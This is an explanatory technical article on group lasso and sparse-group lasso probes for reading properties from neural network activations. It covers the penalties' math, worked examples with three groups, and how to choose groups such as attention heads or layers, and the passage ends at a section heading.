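# Group lasso and sparse-group lasso probes over neural network units

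## What is a group-sparse probe, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a trained neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a word is a verb. A group-sparse probe restricts which of these activations the classifier uses. Before training, the researcher sorts the activations into blocks, such as the outputs of one attention head or of one layer. Training penalizes nonzero weights in every block, so blocks that improve the prediction too little end up with weights of exactly zero. The researcher gets both a prediction and a list of the blocks used to make it.

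The group lasso penalty keeps or drops whole blocks of activations, and the sparse-group lasso penalty also drops single activations inside the blocks it keeps. Both come from statistics, where variables often fall into natural groups, such as the genes in one biological pathway. Probes use these penalties to find which parts of a neural network a given property can be read from.

### Units, heads and layers

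A unit is one activation, a single number that the network computes for a given input. In a convolutional image network, each filter slides over the image and produces a map of values called a channel. The value of a channel at one position is a unit.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a running sum that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to. The vector after a given layer is that layer's hidden state, and each of its coordinates is a unit. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, or about 131,000 hidden-state units per token.

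The layers contain two kinds of component, attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. In the notation of *Focusing on Language* (2025), a head applies three linear maps to the incoming hidden state to form queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and outputs $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. The network then concatenates the outputs of all heads in the layer and multiplies them by one matrix. Each head has its own block of coordinates until this multiplication mixes the heads together. The MLP processes each token separately. Its units, the "neurons" in the narrow sense, are the outputs of a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate individually.

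That nonlinearity matters when selecting single units. Gurnee and colleagues argue that because it acts on each coordinate separately, an individual MLP neuron is more likely to be meaningful on its own. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so there is little reason to expect a few of its coordinates to encode a property. Researchers often select hidden-state coordinates anyway, and call them neurons too.

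### What a probe's accuracy shows

Write $h$ for the vector of units that the probe receives. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

with one weight in $w$ for each unit and a constant $b$. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples, while the network's own parameters stay frozen. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the basic idea simple, and his review gives much of its space to the limitations of the method.

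High accuracy on new examples shows that a linear rule can recover the property from the activations. A linear probe may fail on a property that a more flexible decoder would find, so low accuracy does not show that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction between the presence of information and its linear decodability. A probe can also score well by memorising which words carry which label. The usual check is a control task that gives each word type a random label, as described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). If a probe does well on random labels too, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

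Accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, yet those tokens had no causal influence on the network's answer. In the middle layers, the tokens did influence the answer, but the probe could read the count only weakly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the weights of a true/false probe on a language model also did not, on their own, identify the features that drove the output. Similarly, when a group-sparse probe gives a block non-zero weights, one can read the property from that block, but determining whether the network relies on the block requires an intervention on the network.

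### How earlier probes chose units

An ordinary probe gives nearly every unit some weight, so it doesn't show which units carry the information. A ridge penalty, which adds the sum of squared weights to the training loss, doesn't solve this. The penalty on a weight near zero is so small that weights shrink without reaching zero. The lasso instead adds the sum of absolute weights, multiplied by a penalty strength λ. This penalty grows at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero, so a unit's weight stays at exactly zero unless using the unit reduces the training loss by more than it increases the penalty. The elastic net adds both penalties.

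In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues trained elastic-net probes on four language models. For BERT, they joined the hidden states of all layers into one vector of 9,984 units. They ranked the units by absolute weight, then retrained the probe on more and more of the top-ranked units until its accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. For part-of-speech tagging, 400 units were enough, giving 95.86% accuracy compared with 96.04% for all 9,984. The smaller probe also memorised less, as shown by a gap of about 32 points between its accuracy on the real task and on a control task, compared with 14 for the full probe. CCG supertagging, a richer syntactic task, took 1,500 units.

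In the same study, Durrani and colleagues also kept only the top-ranked fifth of the units in the probe's input, set the rest to zero, and compared the result with a random fifth. On part-of-speech tagging in BERT, the top fifth scored 90% and the random fifth 28%, so the ranking clearly mattered. On CCG supertagging, the scores were 75% and 71%. The researchers attributed the small gap to redundancy, with the information spread so widely that almost any large sample of units contains much of it. This is another reason for caution, because a ranking that barely beats a random selection is weak evidence of where the information is. BERT's top units came from every layer, while those of the other models were concentrated in fewer layers.

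Gurnee and colleagues set the number of units directly, using a k-sparse probe with at most $k$ non-zero weights. Finding the best $k$ units among thousands is a hard combinatorial problem, which they solved exactly for small $k$. For larger $k$ they retrained the probe repeatedly, each time on the units with the largest weights in the previous round. They fitted these probes, one layer at a time, for more than 100 properties in seven models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. With $k=1$ they found single MLP neurons that were active almost only on French text, or on Go code. Other properties had no such neuron. Several neurons responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, and only the sum of three of them separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tried. In such cases, the probe needs to locate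 a small set of units. Gurnee and colleagues also note that a search for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that are redundant with one another in the probing data.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained probes to tell the originals from the copies in six open models with between one and nine billion parameters. To test whether a few units encode the distinction, they joined the hidden states of all layers and fitted an ordinary lasso probe, adjusting λ until between 0.01% and 0.5% of the weights remained nonzero. They then refitted a ridge probe on only the units with nonzero weights and compared it with ridge probes on 30 random sets of the same number of units.

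About ten units were enough for the refitted probe to work well on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one member is ungrammatical. The random sets did worse, most clearly at the smallest sizes, but still reached a non-trivial score. Wang and colleagues conclude that most layers carry some of the signal and that a small subset of units carries a disproportionate share. The selected units were scattered over many layers, with a concentration in the last. Since even random sets work to a degree, many other short lists would probably predict nearly as well as the one the lasso returned, so it is hard to say what is special about the units it chose.

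### Two identical units

The problem arises when many units carry nearly the same signal, which is common in large networks. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a linear map can predict one attention head's vectors from those of other heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five best predictor heads explained on average 76% of the variance in a target head's key vectors.

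Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, described what the lasso does with such data long before anyone applied it to transformers. From a set of highly correlated variables it tends to keep one, and which one is close to arbitrary. A small example shows why. Suppose that two units have the same value on every input. The probe's output then depends only on the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$, and every way of splitting that sum gives the same predictions. Only the penalty can distinguish one split from another. For a sum of 1:

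| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Lasso: $\lvert w_1\rvert+\lvert w_2\rvert$ | Euclidean length: $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.22 |

When two units are identical, the lasso penalty is the same for every non-negative split of a fixed total weight between them, so the solution is not unique. Either unit can take all the weight, or both can share it. The Euclidean length of the pair of weights is smallest only when the split is equal. In a real network, two units are almost never identical, so the lasso normally has one solution. But when the units differ only by a little noise, which one gets the weight depends on the noise in the training sample, and a fresh sample may reverse the choice.

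The elastic net also removes the tie, since its squared term is smallest at the equal split. Zou and Hastie prove that when two standardised variables with correlation $\rho$ receive weights of the same sign, the weights differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, so close duplicates get nearly equal weights. They also point out that when there are more variables than examples, the lasso can keep at most as many variables as there are examples, which matters when labels are scarce. A lasso regression on 500 labelled sentences could keep no more than 500 of the 131,000 hidden-state units in Llama-3.1-8B, however many of them carry the signal.

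The elastic net makes the choice among duplicates less arbitrary, but it still returns a list of single units, and the list is longer because the duplicates now come in together. At the 0.5% setting of Wang and colleagues, a selection from Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 650 members. Such a list is hard to test by switching off its members, because they are spread across many layers and don't correspond as a set to any component of the network. A change in the output would be difficult to trace to a particular computation. The list is also hard to interpret, for the reason given above about the axes of the residual stream.

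### What grouping offers, and what it costs

A group penalty makes the probe select blocks of units, such as heads or layers, rather than individual units. The group lasso penalizes the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the blocks' weight vectors, so each block is kept or dropped as a whole. Duplicate units within a kept block share the weight, as in the table. The result is a finding such as "these four heads suffice to predict the property". A researcher can then ablate a selected head or layer (replace its activations and measure the effect) or compare it with what others have found about the same component.

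A group-sparse probe requires someone to choose the blocks before fitting, and the penalty cannot correct a bad choice. Suppose the informative units are one coordinate in each of twenty heads. A group lasso over heads must then keep all twenty heads whole or lose part of the signal, whereas the plain lasso could keep just those twenty units. The sparse-group lasso reduces this problem because it can drop uninformative units inside a block it keeps, but its blocks are also fixed in advance.

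A group penalty settles the choice among duplicate units only when they share a block. If two blocks contain identical units, the group lasso penalty is the same whatever share of a given weight vector goes to the first block, with the remainder going to the second, because the two lengths always add up to the same total. The lasso has the same problem with two identical units. Since attention heads are so predictable from one another, near-ties between them could realistically occur.

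### Where the evidence comes from

Few published probes of network units use a group penalty. The group lasso is well established in deep learning, but mostly as a penalty on the network's own weights. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, use a reweighted version to find out which input variables matter to a network, and they prove that the method finds the right ones for a certain class of networks with one hidden layer. *Searching for Minimal Optimal Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same idea to the number of hidden nodes. In both cases the penalty shapes the network during training, whereas a probe leaves the network unchanged. These studies therefore provide evidence about how the penalty behaves, but almost none about what a frozen model encodes.

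Most of what we can say about group-sparse probes has to come from related work. Lasso, elastic-net and k-sparse probes also use frozen activations, but they don't group units into blocks. Pruning studies do use blocks, removing whole channels or heads, but the goal is a smaller network that still performs well. Steering studies add a vector to the activations to change the output, so they test influence on behaviour, which a probe does not. Brain decoding is the closest mathematically. Researchers predict what a person sees or does from recorded brain activity, with voxels or electrodes in place of units and brain regions as possible blocks.

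## What do the group lasso and sparse-group lasso penalties do to a probe's weights?

To fit a group-sparse probe, a researcher minimises the sum of a loss, which measures how badly the probe predicts the training labels, and a penalty, which grows with the weights. Suppose group $g$ contains $p_g$ units, and write $w_g$ for the vector of their weights and $\lVert w_g\rVert$ for its Euclidean length. The sparse-group lasso probe minimises

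$$L(w,b)+\lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_j |w_j|+(1-\alpha)\sum_g \sqrt{p_g}\,\lVert w_g\rVert\Big].$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ multiplies the whole penalty, and the mixing weight $\alpha$, from 0 to 1, is the share given to the lasso part. The penalty is the lasso when $\alpha=1$ and the group lasso when $\alpha=0$. If every group has one unit, the two sums are equal and $\alpha$ makes no difference.

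Bakin proposed the group lasso penalty in 1999, and Yuan and Lin (2006) applied it to linear regression with categorical variables in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*. A variable with four categories enters a regression as three columns, and a researcher wants to keep or drop all three together. Yuan and Lin objected that the lasso selects columns by their individual strength, and so often keeps more variables than necessary. The group lasso produces no zeros inside a group that it keeps, so Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) added the lasso term back to form the sparse-group lasso in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*. Simon, Friedman and colleagues (2013) introduced the version with a single $\lambda$ and a mixing weight.

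### The loss, and the scale of λ

For a numerical property, $L$ is usually half the sum of squared errors. For a yes-or-no property, Meier, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2008), in *The group lasso for logistic regression*, put the logistic loss in its place:

$$L(w,b)=\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\big),$$

where $h_i$ holds the activations for example $i$ and the label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. They leave the constant $b$ out of the penalty, since it belongs to no group and lets the probe match the overall share of positive labels.

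When a probe has more units than labelled examples, some linear rule can usually separate the two classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the logistic loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so no best probe exists. Meier and colleagues prove that adding the penalty guarantees a minimum for every $\lambda>0$, provided that both labels occur in the data.

Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not directly comparable. Yuan and Lin use half the *sum* of squared errors. Liang, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use half the *mean* in *sparsegl*, their paper on a software package for the sparse-group lasso. With 100 examples, a $\lambda$ of 1.6 on the first scale is 0.016 on the second. Some papers also use a separate strength for each part of the penalty. The sum of the two strengths is then $\lambda$, and the lasso strength divided by that sum is $\alpha$, as long as both versions treat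 group size the same way.

### Why whole groups vanish

Suppose first that a probe uses the group lasso and that every weight in group $g$ is zero. For each unit $j$ in the group, let $c_j$ be the sum, over the training examples, of the unit's activation times the residual, which is the part of the label that the rest of the probe doesn't explain. With squared loss, the residual is the label minus the prediction. With logistic loss, it is the label, coded as 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability. So $c_j$ is a kind of unscaled correlation between the unit's activation and the residual.

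Now move $w_g$ a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ away from zero. The loss falls fastest if the new weights are proportional to the $c_j$, and it then falls by about $\lVert c_g\rVert\,\varepsilon$, where $c_g$ is the vector of the group's $c_j$. The penalty rises by $\lambda\sqrt{p_g}\,\varepsilon$ in every direction. The move therefore pays only if

$$\lVert c_g\rVert>\lambda\sqrt{p_g}.$$

A group's weights all stay at exactly zero if no small move away from zero lowers the objective. The objective is convex, so no larger move would lower it either. Yuan and Lin derive this condition for squared loss, and Meier and colleagues use the same condition for logistic loss.

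Whether a penalty removes whole groups of weights depends on its shape at zero. The graph of $|w|$ has a kink there, and the higher-dimensional graph of $\lVert w_g\rVert$ has the tip of a cone. Liang and colleagues attribute the removal of whole groups to this tip, where $\lVert w_g\rVert$ has no derivative. A ridge penalty is smooth at zero, so it almost never sets a group exactly to zero.

The cone is smooth away from its tip, so single units don't drop out of a group that the group lasso keeps. Suppose $w_g$ has length 0.8 and one of its weights is zero. Giving that unit a weight of 0.01 lengthens the vector to $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.01^2}$, an increase of about 0.00006. If the whole group had been at zero, the same weight would have added 0.01 to the length, 160 times as much. Because a small weight adds so little to the penalty when the group is already nonzero, a unit gets some weight unless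 its correlation with the unexplained part is exactly zero. Meier and colleagues write that the weights in a group are in general either all zero or all nonzero. So if a group lasso probe keeps an attention head, the number of nonzero weights in that head doesn't indicate how many of its units matter.

The lasso part of the sparse-group penalty can set individual weights to zero within a kept group, because it has a kink at zero for each weight, whatever the other weights are. A unit in a kept group gets a nonzero weight only if its correlation with what the other units leave unexplained exceeds $\alpha\lambda$ in absolute value.

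### The proximal step

Fitting algorithms, which come later, impose these conditions through an update called the proximal step. Let $v_g$ be the weights that group $g$ would get from a step that reduces the loss alone. The proximal step replaces them with the $w_g$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w_g-v_g\rVert^2+\alpha\lambda\sum_{j\in g}|w_j|+(1-\alpha)\lambda\sqrt{p_g}\,\lVert w_g\rVert,$$

a compromise between staying close to $v_g$ and keeping the penalty small. (If the step on the loss has size $t$, then $t$ also multiplies both penalty terms.)

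The solution takes only a few lines. Suppose that $w_g$ is not all zeros. For a weight $w_j$ that isn't zero, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v_j-\alpha\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)=w_j\Big(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)\lambda\sqrt{p_g}}{\lVert w_g\rVert}\Big).$$

The right-hand side has the same sign as $w_j$. So $v_j$ must have that sign as well, and its absolute value must exceed $\alpha\lambda$. The left-hand side is then just $v_j$ moved towards zero by $\alpha\lambda$. If instead $|v_j|\le\alpha\lambda$, the kink in the lasso part holds $w_j$ at zero. One formula, called soft-thresholding, covers both cases:

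$$s_j=\mathrm{sign}(v_j)\,\max(|v_j|-\alpha\lambda,\,0).$$

The vector $s_g$ of these values equals $w_g$ times a positive number, so the two point in the same direction. Comparing their lengths gives $\lVert s_g\rVert=\lVert w_g\rVert+(1-\alpha)\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$. This is possible only if $s_g$ is longer than the last term, and otherwise the group is zero. Hence, for nonzero $s_g$,

$$w_g=\max\!\Big(1-\frac{(1-\alpha)\lambda\sqrt{p_g}}{\lVert s_g\rVert},\,0\Big)\,s_g,$$

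and $w_g=0$ when $s_g=0$.

The update first soft-thresholds each weight, pulling it towards zero by $\alpha\lambda$ and stopping at zero. It then shortens the group's remaining vector by $(1-\alpha)\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$, or sets the whole group to zero if the vector is no longer than that. Liang and colleagues give the same update but omit the size factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ from their notation. The shortening multiplies every weight in the group by the same number, which preserves their ratios, so only the soft-thresholding can remove one unit while keeping another in the same group.

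### Three groups at λ = 1.6

The difference between the penalties is easiest to see when the units are orthonormal, meaning that the squares of each unit's activations sum to 1 over the training examples and the products of any two units' activations sum to 0. Squared loss then equals $\tfrac12\lVert w-c\rVert^2$ plus a constant, where $c_j$ is now the correlation of unit $j$ with the label itself, so the objective separates into one problem per group. One proximal step from $v=c$ gives the exact solution, a special case that Friedman and colleagues also write out. Real activations are not orthonormal, but readers can check this example by hand.

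Suppose there are three groups of four units. In group A, one unit has a correlation of 3 with the label and the others have none. In group B, all four units have a correlation of 2. In group C, two units have a correlation of 1.8 and the others have none. These correlations are unscaled, so they can exceed 1. With 100 examples, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$, and activations centred on zero, a value of 3 is an ordinary correlation coefficient of 0.3.

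| Group | Correlations with the label | Lasso ($\alpha=1$) | Sparse-group lasso ($\alpha=0.5$) | Group lasso ($\alpha=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | all zero |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| C | 1.8, 1.8, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 | all zero | all zero |

The lasso subtracts 1.6 from each correlation and ignores the groups. All seven informative units survive, so the lasso keeps something from every group.

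For the group lasso, the threshold on a group's length is $1.6\times\sqrt4=3.2$. Group A has length 3 and group C has length $\sqrt{1.8^2+1.8^2}\approx2.55$. Both are below the threshold, so all their weights become zero. Group B has length $\sqrt{4\times2^2}=4$, so its weights are multiplied by $1-3.2/4=0.2$, which turns each 2 into 0.4.

The sparse-group lasso with $\alpha=0.5$ first subtracts $0.5\times1.6=0.8$ from each correlation. This leaves 2.2 for the one informative unit in A, 1.2 for each unit in B and 1.0 for each of the two informative units in C. The group threshold is $0.5\times1.6\times2=1.6$. Group A has length 2.2, so its informative unit gets a weight of $2.2-1.6=0.6$. Group B has length 2.4, so its factor is $1-1.6/2.4=1/3$ and each weight becomes 0.4. Group C has length $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which is below the threshold, so all its weights become zero.

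The penalty that selects the groups also makes the surviving weights much smaller than they would be in an unpenalised probe. In group B, they fall from 2 to 0.4. This shrinkage is one reason to refit a probe on the selected units with a milder penalty, as Wang and colleagues did after their lasso selection.

### One strong unit in a large group

At this setting, the group lasso discards the best single predictor in the data. Dividing its condition for keeping a group by $\sqrt{p_g}$ shows why:

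$$\sqrt{\frac1{p_g}\sum_{j\in g}c_j^2}>\lambda.$$

With orthonormal units, the group lasso keeps a group only if the root mean square of its correlations exceeds $\lambda$. Here $\lambda = 1.6$, so the penalty keeps B, whose root mean square is 2, and drops A (1.5) and C (about 1.27). Group A's three uninformative units lower its root mean square. In this example, the share of the label's variation that a group can explain is proportional to the sum of its squared correlations, so dropping A and C loses 49% of what the twelve units can explain.

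Using the same $\lambda$ for both penalties puts the group lasso at a slight disadvantage, because its penalty is never smaller than the lasso's. The two are equal when all the weights in a group have the same absolute value $a$, since then $\sqrt{p_g}\,\lVert w_g\rVert=p_g a$. This is why group B gets weights of 0.4 whatever the value of $\alpha$. When the weights are less even, the group penalty is larger. For example, a single nonzero weight of size $a$ in a group of four adds $\lambda a$ to the lasso objective and $2\lambda a$ to the group lasso objective. Changing $\lambda$ wouldn't remove the difference between the two methods, because the lasso doesn't keep B without A at any $\lambda$, while the group lasso never keeps A without B.

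The mixing weight can change the outcome for A. A lone informative unit survives the sparse-group lasso if its correlation exceeds

$$\lambda\big[\alpha+(1-\alpha)\sqrt{p_g}\big].$$

For group A at $\lambda=1.6$, this happens once $\alpha$ is above 0.125. Group C, whose signal is weaker but less concentrated, needs an $\alpha$ above about 0.70.

A lone informative unit's handicap grows with the square root of its group's size. If the group is a whole layer of 4,096 units, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the unit needs a correlation above 64 times $\lambda$ to get a nonzero weight under the group lasso, compared with just $\lambda$ under the lasso. If $\lambda$ corresponds to a correlation coefficient of 0.02, the unit would need an impossible coefficient of 1.28. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ lowers the requirement only to 32.5 times $\lambda$, and even $\alpha=0.95$ leaves it at about 4 times $\lambda$. The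 orthonormal case exaggerates the problem, because in a real layer other units correlate with the strong one and so also with the label, which raises the group's root mean square correlation. Still, a researcher looking for single neurons like the French-text neurons of Gurnee and colleagues has little reason to use a group lasso over whole layers.

Theory for ordinary regression supports the same conclusion. Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, prove that the group lasso outperforms the lasso when the signal is "strongly group-sparse", meaning roughly that the informative variables fill a small number of groups. Group B fits this description, unlike group A. Their theory also predicts limitations of the group lasso, which their simulations confirm.

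The group lasso's choice of groups does not depend on the axes used inside a group, an advantage that the sparse-group lasso lacks. Suppose that the four units of group A are coordinates of a hidden state, and that we rotate the axes so that the same signal is spread evenly over the four new coordinates, each with a correlation of 1.5. The correlation vector still has length 3, so the group lasso drops the group as before. The lasso, which kept the strong unit at 1.4 before the rotation, now drops all four coordinates because 1.5 is below its threshold of 1.6. The sparse-group lasso with $\alpha=0.5$ also kept the group before the rotation and now drops it, because soft-thresholding leaves 0.7 per coordinate, which gives a length of 1.4, below the group threshold of 1.6. Yuan and Lin made the same objection to the lasso for categorical variables, where the selection can change with how the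 categories are coded. This sensitivity does little harm for MLP neurons, whose axes have a meaning of their own, but hidden states have no preferred axes, so their selection depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### What the group-size weights do

The factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ is still the usual convention, though some versions of the penalty omit it. Yuan and Lin preferred it because the results then resemble those of the standard analysis-of-variance tests in a balanced experiment. Meier and colleagues use it to keep each group's penalty in proportion to its number of weights. In *Safe Screening Rules for Group SLOPE*, Bao, Lu and Zhang (2025) study a more general method that applies different penalty strengths to the groups. They recover the group lasso by making the strengths equal and setting the group weights to the square root of group size.

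Without the size factor, the group lasso compares the length of a group's correlation vector with $\lambda$. That length grows with the number of units even if none of them is informative. Suppose chance alone gives every unit a correlation of typical size $\sigma$. A group of 400 uninformative units then has a length of about $20\sigma$, while a group of four units that each have a true correlation of $4\sigma$ has a length of only about $8\sigma$. Any $\lambda$ low enough to keep the small, informative group also keeps the large group of noise. With the factor, the comparison uses root mean squares, which are about $4\sigma$ for the informative group and $\sigma$ for the noise, so a $\lambda$ between those values keeps only the informative group.

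The size factor removes a strong bias towards large groups but leaves a mild one towards small groups. The small-group bias remains because the root mean square of a few noisy correlations can be well above $\sigma$, whereas that of many is close to it. If the noise is Gaussian and independent across units, and $\lambda=1.5\sigma$, a group of one uninformative unit is selected about 13% of the time, a group of four about 6% of the time, and a group of 400 practically never.

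When all groups have the same size, as the heads of a transformer usually do, omitting the factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ only changes the meaning of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. In the three-group example, an unweighted group lasso keeps all three groups with $\lambda=1.6$, and with $\lambda=3.2$ it gives the same weights as the weighted version at 1.6. In the sparse-group lasso, omitting the factor also changes the balance between the group and lasso terms, so the weighted penalty with $\lambda=1.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$ is identical to an unweighted one with $\lambda=2.4$ and $\alpha=1/3$. Two probes reported with $\alpha=0.5$ may therefore have been trained with different penalties, and the difference grows with group size.

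Group sizes differ much more when the groups follow anatomy, as in brain decoding. In *Toward Probabilistic Diagnosis and Understanding of Depression Based on Functional MRI Data*, Shimizu, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2015) classified 31 patients with depression and 31 healthy people from their brain activity, using 14,055 voxels grouped into 105 brain areas. They wrote the lasso, group lasso and sparse-group lasso as one logistic objective, with separate strengths for the lasso and group lasso terms but no group-size factor. An area with many voxels therefore faces the same threshold as an area with few, even though its correlation vector tends to be longer. Such a classifier may select some areas partly because they are large, and the same would be true of a probe that put heads and whole layers into one unweighted penalty.

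## Which units should form a group?

The choice of groups determines what a researcher can learn from the selection. Grouping units by layer shows which layers the probe selects, and grouping them by attention head shows which heads it selects. Strictly, a group is a set of probe weights. In a yes-or-no probe, each unit has one weight, so a group of weights is also a group of units. A probe that sorts inputs into ten classes has ten weights per unit, so a group can contain only some of a unit's weights.

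The table lists the usual groupings, with sizes for Llama-3.1-8B and for ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, given a 224 × 224 pixel image. The sizes assume one weight per unit, except in the rows for classes and tasks.

| Group | What a selected group means | Llama-3.1-8B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit across all classes | The unit helps to separate at least some classes | one weight per class | one weight per class |
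| One channel across positions | The filter's output is informative somewhere in the image | no channels | 3,136 (first stage) to 49 (last stage) |
| One attention head | The head's output helps the prediction | 128 | no heads |
| One layer | The activations at that depth help the prediction | 4,096 (hidden state) or 14,336 (MLP neurons) | 802,816 (first stage) to 100,352 (last stage) |
| One unit across tasks or datasets | The unit helps in at least one of them | one weight per task | one weight per task |
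| A cluster of correlated units | A signal that the cluster's units share helps the prediction | depends on the data | depends on the data |

Averaging each channel over the whole image before fitting leaves one unit per channel, so a group lasso over channels is then the same as the lasso. In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) instead averaged over patches of each map in ResNet-50, which left between about 30,000 and 1.7 million values for the whole network, depending on the patch size. Averaging forces all positions in a patch to share one weight, so it is already a decision about grouping.

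### A group lasso that selects single units

Evci and colleagues trained classifiers on these averaged activations, and on those of a vision transformer, for 19 image tasks with between 2 and 397 classes. They call their penalty a group lasso, yet it selects single units. Arrange the probe's weights in a matrix $W$ with one row per unit and one column per class. The penalty is the ℓ2,1 norm,

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2},$$

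which adds up the Euclidean lengths of the rows. Each row is a group, so dropping a group means dropping one unit for all classes at once. Nothing in the formula connects two units of the same head, channel or layer.

The ℓ2,1 norm differs from a lasso penalty on the entries of $W$. Suppose that three classes each need a weight of 0.5 on some unit. If one unit serves all three, its row has an ℓ2 norm of 0.87. If each class uses a different unit, the norms of the three rows add up to 1.5. The lasso penalty is 1.5 in both cases. Only the ℓ2,1 penalty is lower when classes share a unit, so it tends to select fewer units.

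With two classes, even this distinction disappears and the penalty becomes a lasso. The loss depends only on the difference between a unit's two weights, and for a given difference the row's norm is smallest when the weights are equal and opposite. The norm is then proportional to the absolute value of one weight. A paper can therefore correctly report a "group lasso" probe whose selection has no block structure. The probe's selection depends on which weights share a square root in the penalty. In a separate experiment, Evci and colleagues also put all the weights from one layer under the same square root, and that version does select layers.

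### One unit across several tasks

If the columns of $W$ stand for tasks or datasets instead of classes, the same formula makes several probes share one list of units. A researcher might fit probes for the truth of a statement on four datasets to find units that are useful in all of them. However, a selected unit may not be useful in all four, because a strong effect in one dataset can be enough to select it. It then generally gets a nonzero weight in every dataset, for the reason given earlier about kept groups. These weights can also differ in sign, so a unit that is high for true statements in one dataset and for false ones in another still counts as shared.

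Sharing units across tasks is a poor assumption when the tasks are unrelated. When Evci and colleagues selected units on one image task and used them for another, accuracy on most tasks was lower than with units selected on the task itself, although it sometimes improved for flower and pet recognition. This evidence is indirect because they didn't select units jointly across tasks, but it suggests reserving the shared penalty for several datasets that test the same property.

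### Rotating the axes inside a group

Let $Q$ be a rotation, and replace a group's activations $h_g$ by $Qh_g$. If the probe's weights rotate too, from $w_g$ to $Qw_g$, then

$$(Qw_g)\cdot(Qh_g)=w_g\cdot h_g \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert Qw_g\rVert=\lVert w_g\rVert.$$

Every probe on the old activations therefore has a counterpart on the new ones with the same predictions and the same group lasso penalty, so the group lasso selects the same groups. The lasso part of the sparse-group penalty can differ between the two probes, which is why rotating group A in the earlier example changed the sparse-group lasso's selection.

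Rotating the coordinates within a group does not change the group lasso penalty, which makes the penalty suitable for attention heads. If one rotates a head's 128 output coordinates and undoes the rotation in the next matrix, the network computes the same function. The head is a real component but its coordinates are arbitrary, so a group lasso over heads makes sense, while zeros inside a head mean little. The invariance does not extend to rotations that mix groups. If a researcher split a hidden state into 32 blocks of 128 coordinates, rotating the whole state would mix the blocks, so the selection would depend on the choice of axes.

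Whether the axes of hidden states are arbitrary depends partly on how the transformer normalizes them. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out that LayerNorm, a rescaling step in many transformers, breaks the rotation symmetry because it subtracts the mean over coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. Llama models use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, and its gains can be merged into the next weight matrix, so the trained network keeps the symmetry.

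The training algorithm can still favour some axes. In the small fitting problems of *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the axes changed the matrix that Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, found by about a third of its size, but did not affect plain gradient descent. Many language models have a few hidden-state coordinates with extremely large values, which *From Attention to Activation* (2024) attributes to Adam. A modified Adam that works in rotated axes effectively eliminated them. The paper suggests that these coordinates represent no meaningful feature of the input, since they look the same whatever the input is. However, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that ablating such coordinates significantly lowers performance on downstream tasks, which some researchers take as a sign of task-specific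 knowledge.

The two findings are compatible because a network may rely on a large constant, for instance to set the scale of everything else after normalisation, but a value that barely varies can't help a probe distinguish inputs. So even where training has given one axis a special role, there is little reason to expect that coordinate to encode a property one would probe for.

### Why neighbouring layers make poor groups

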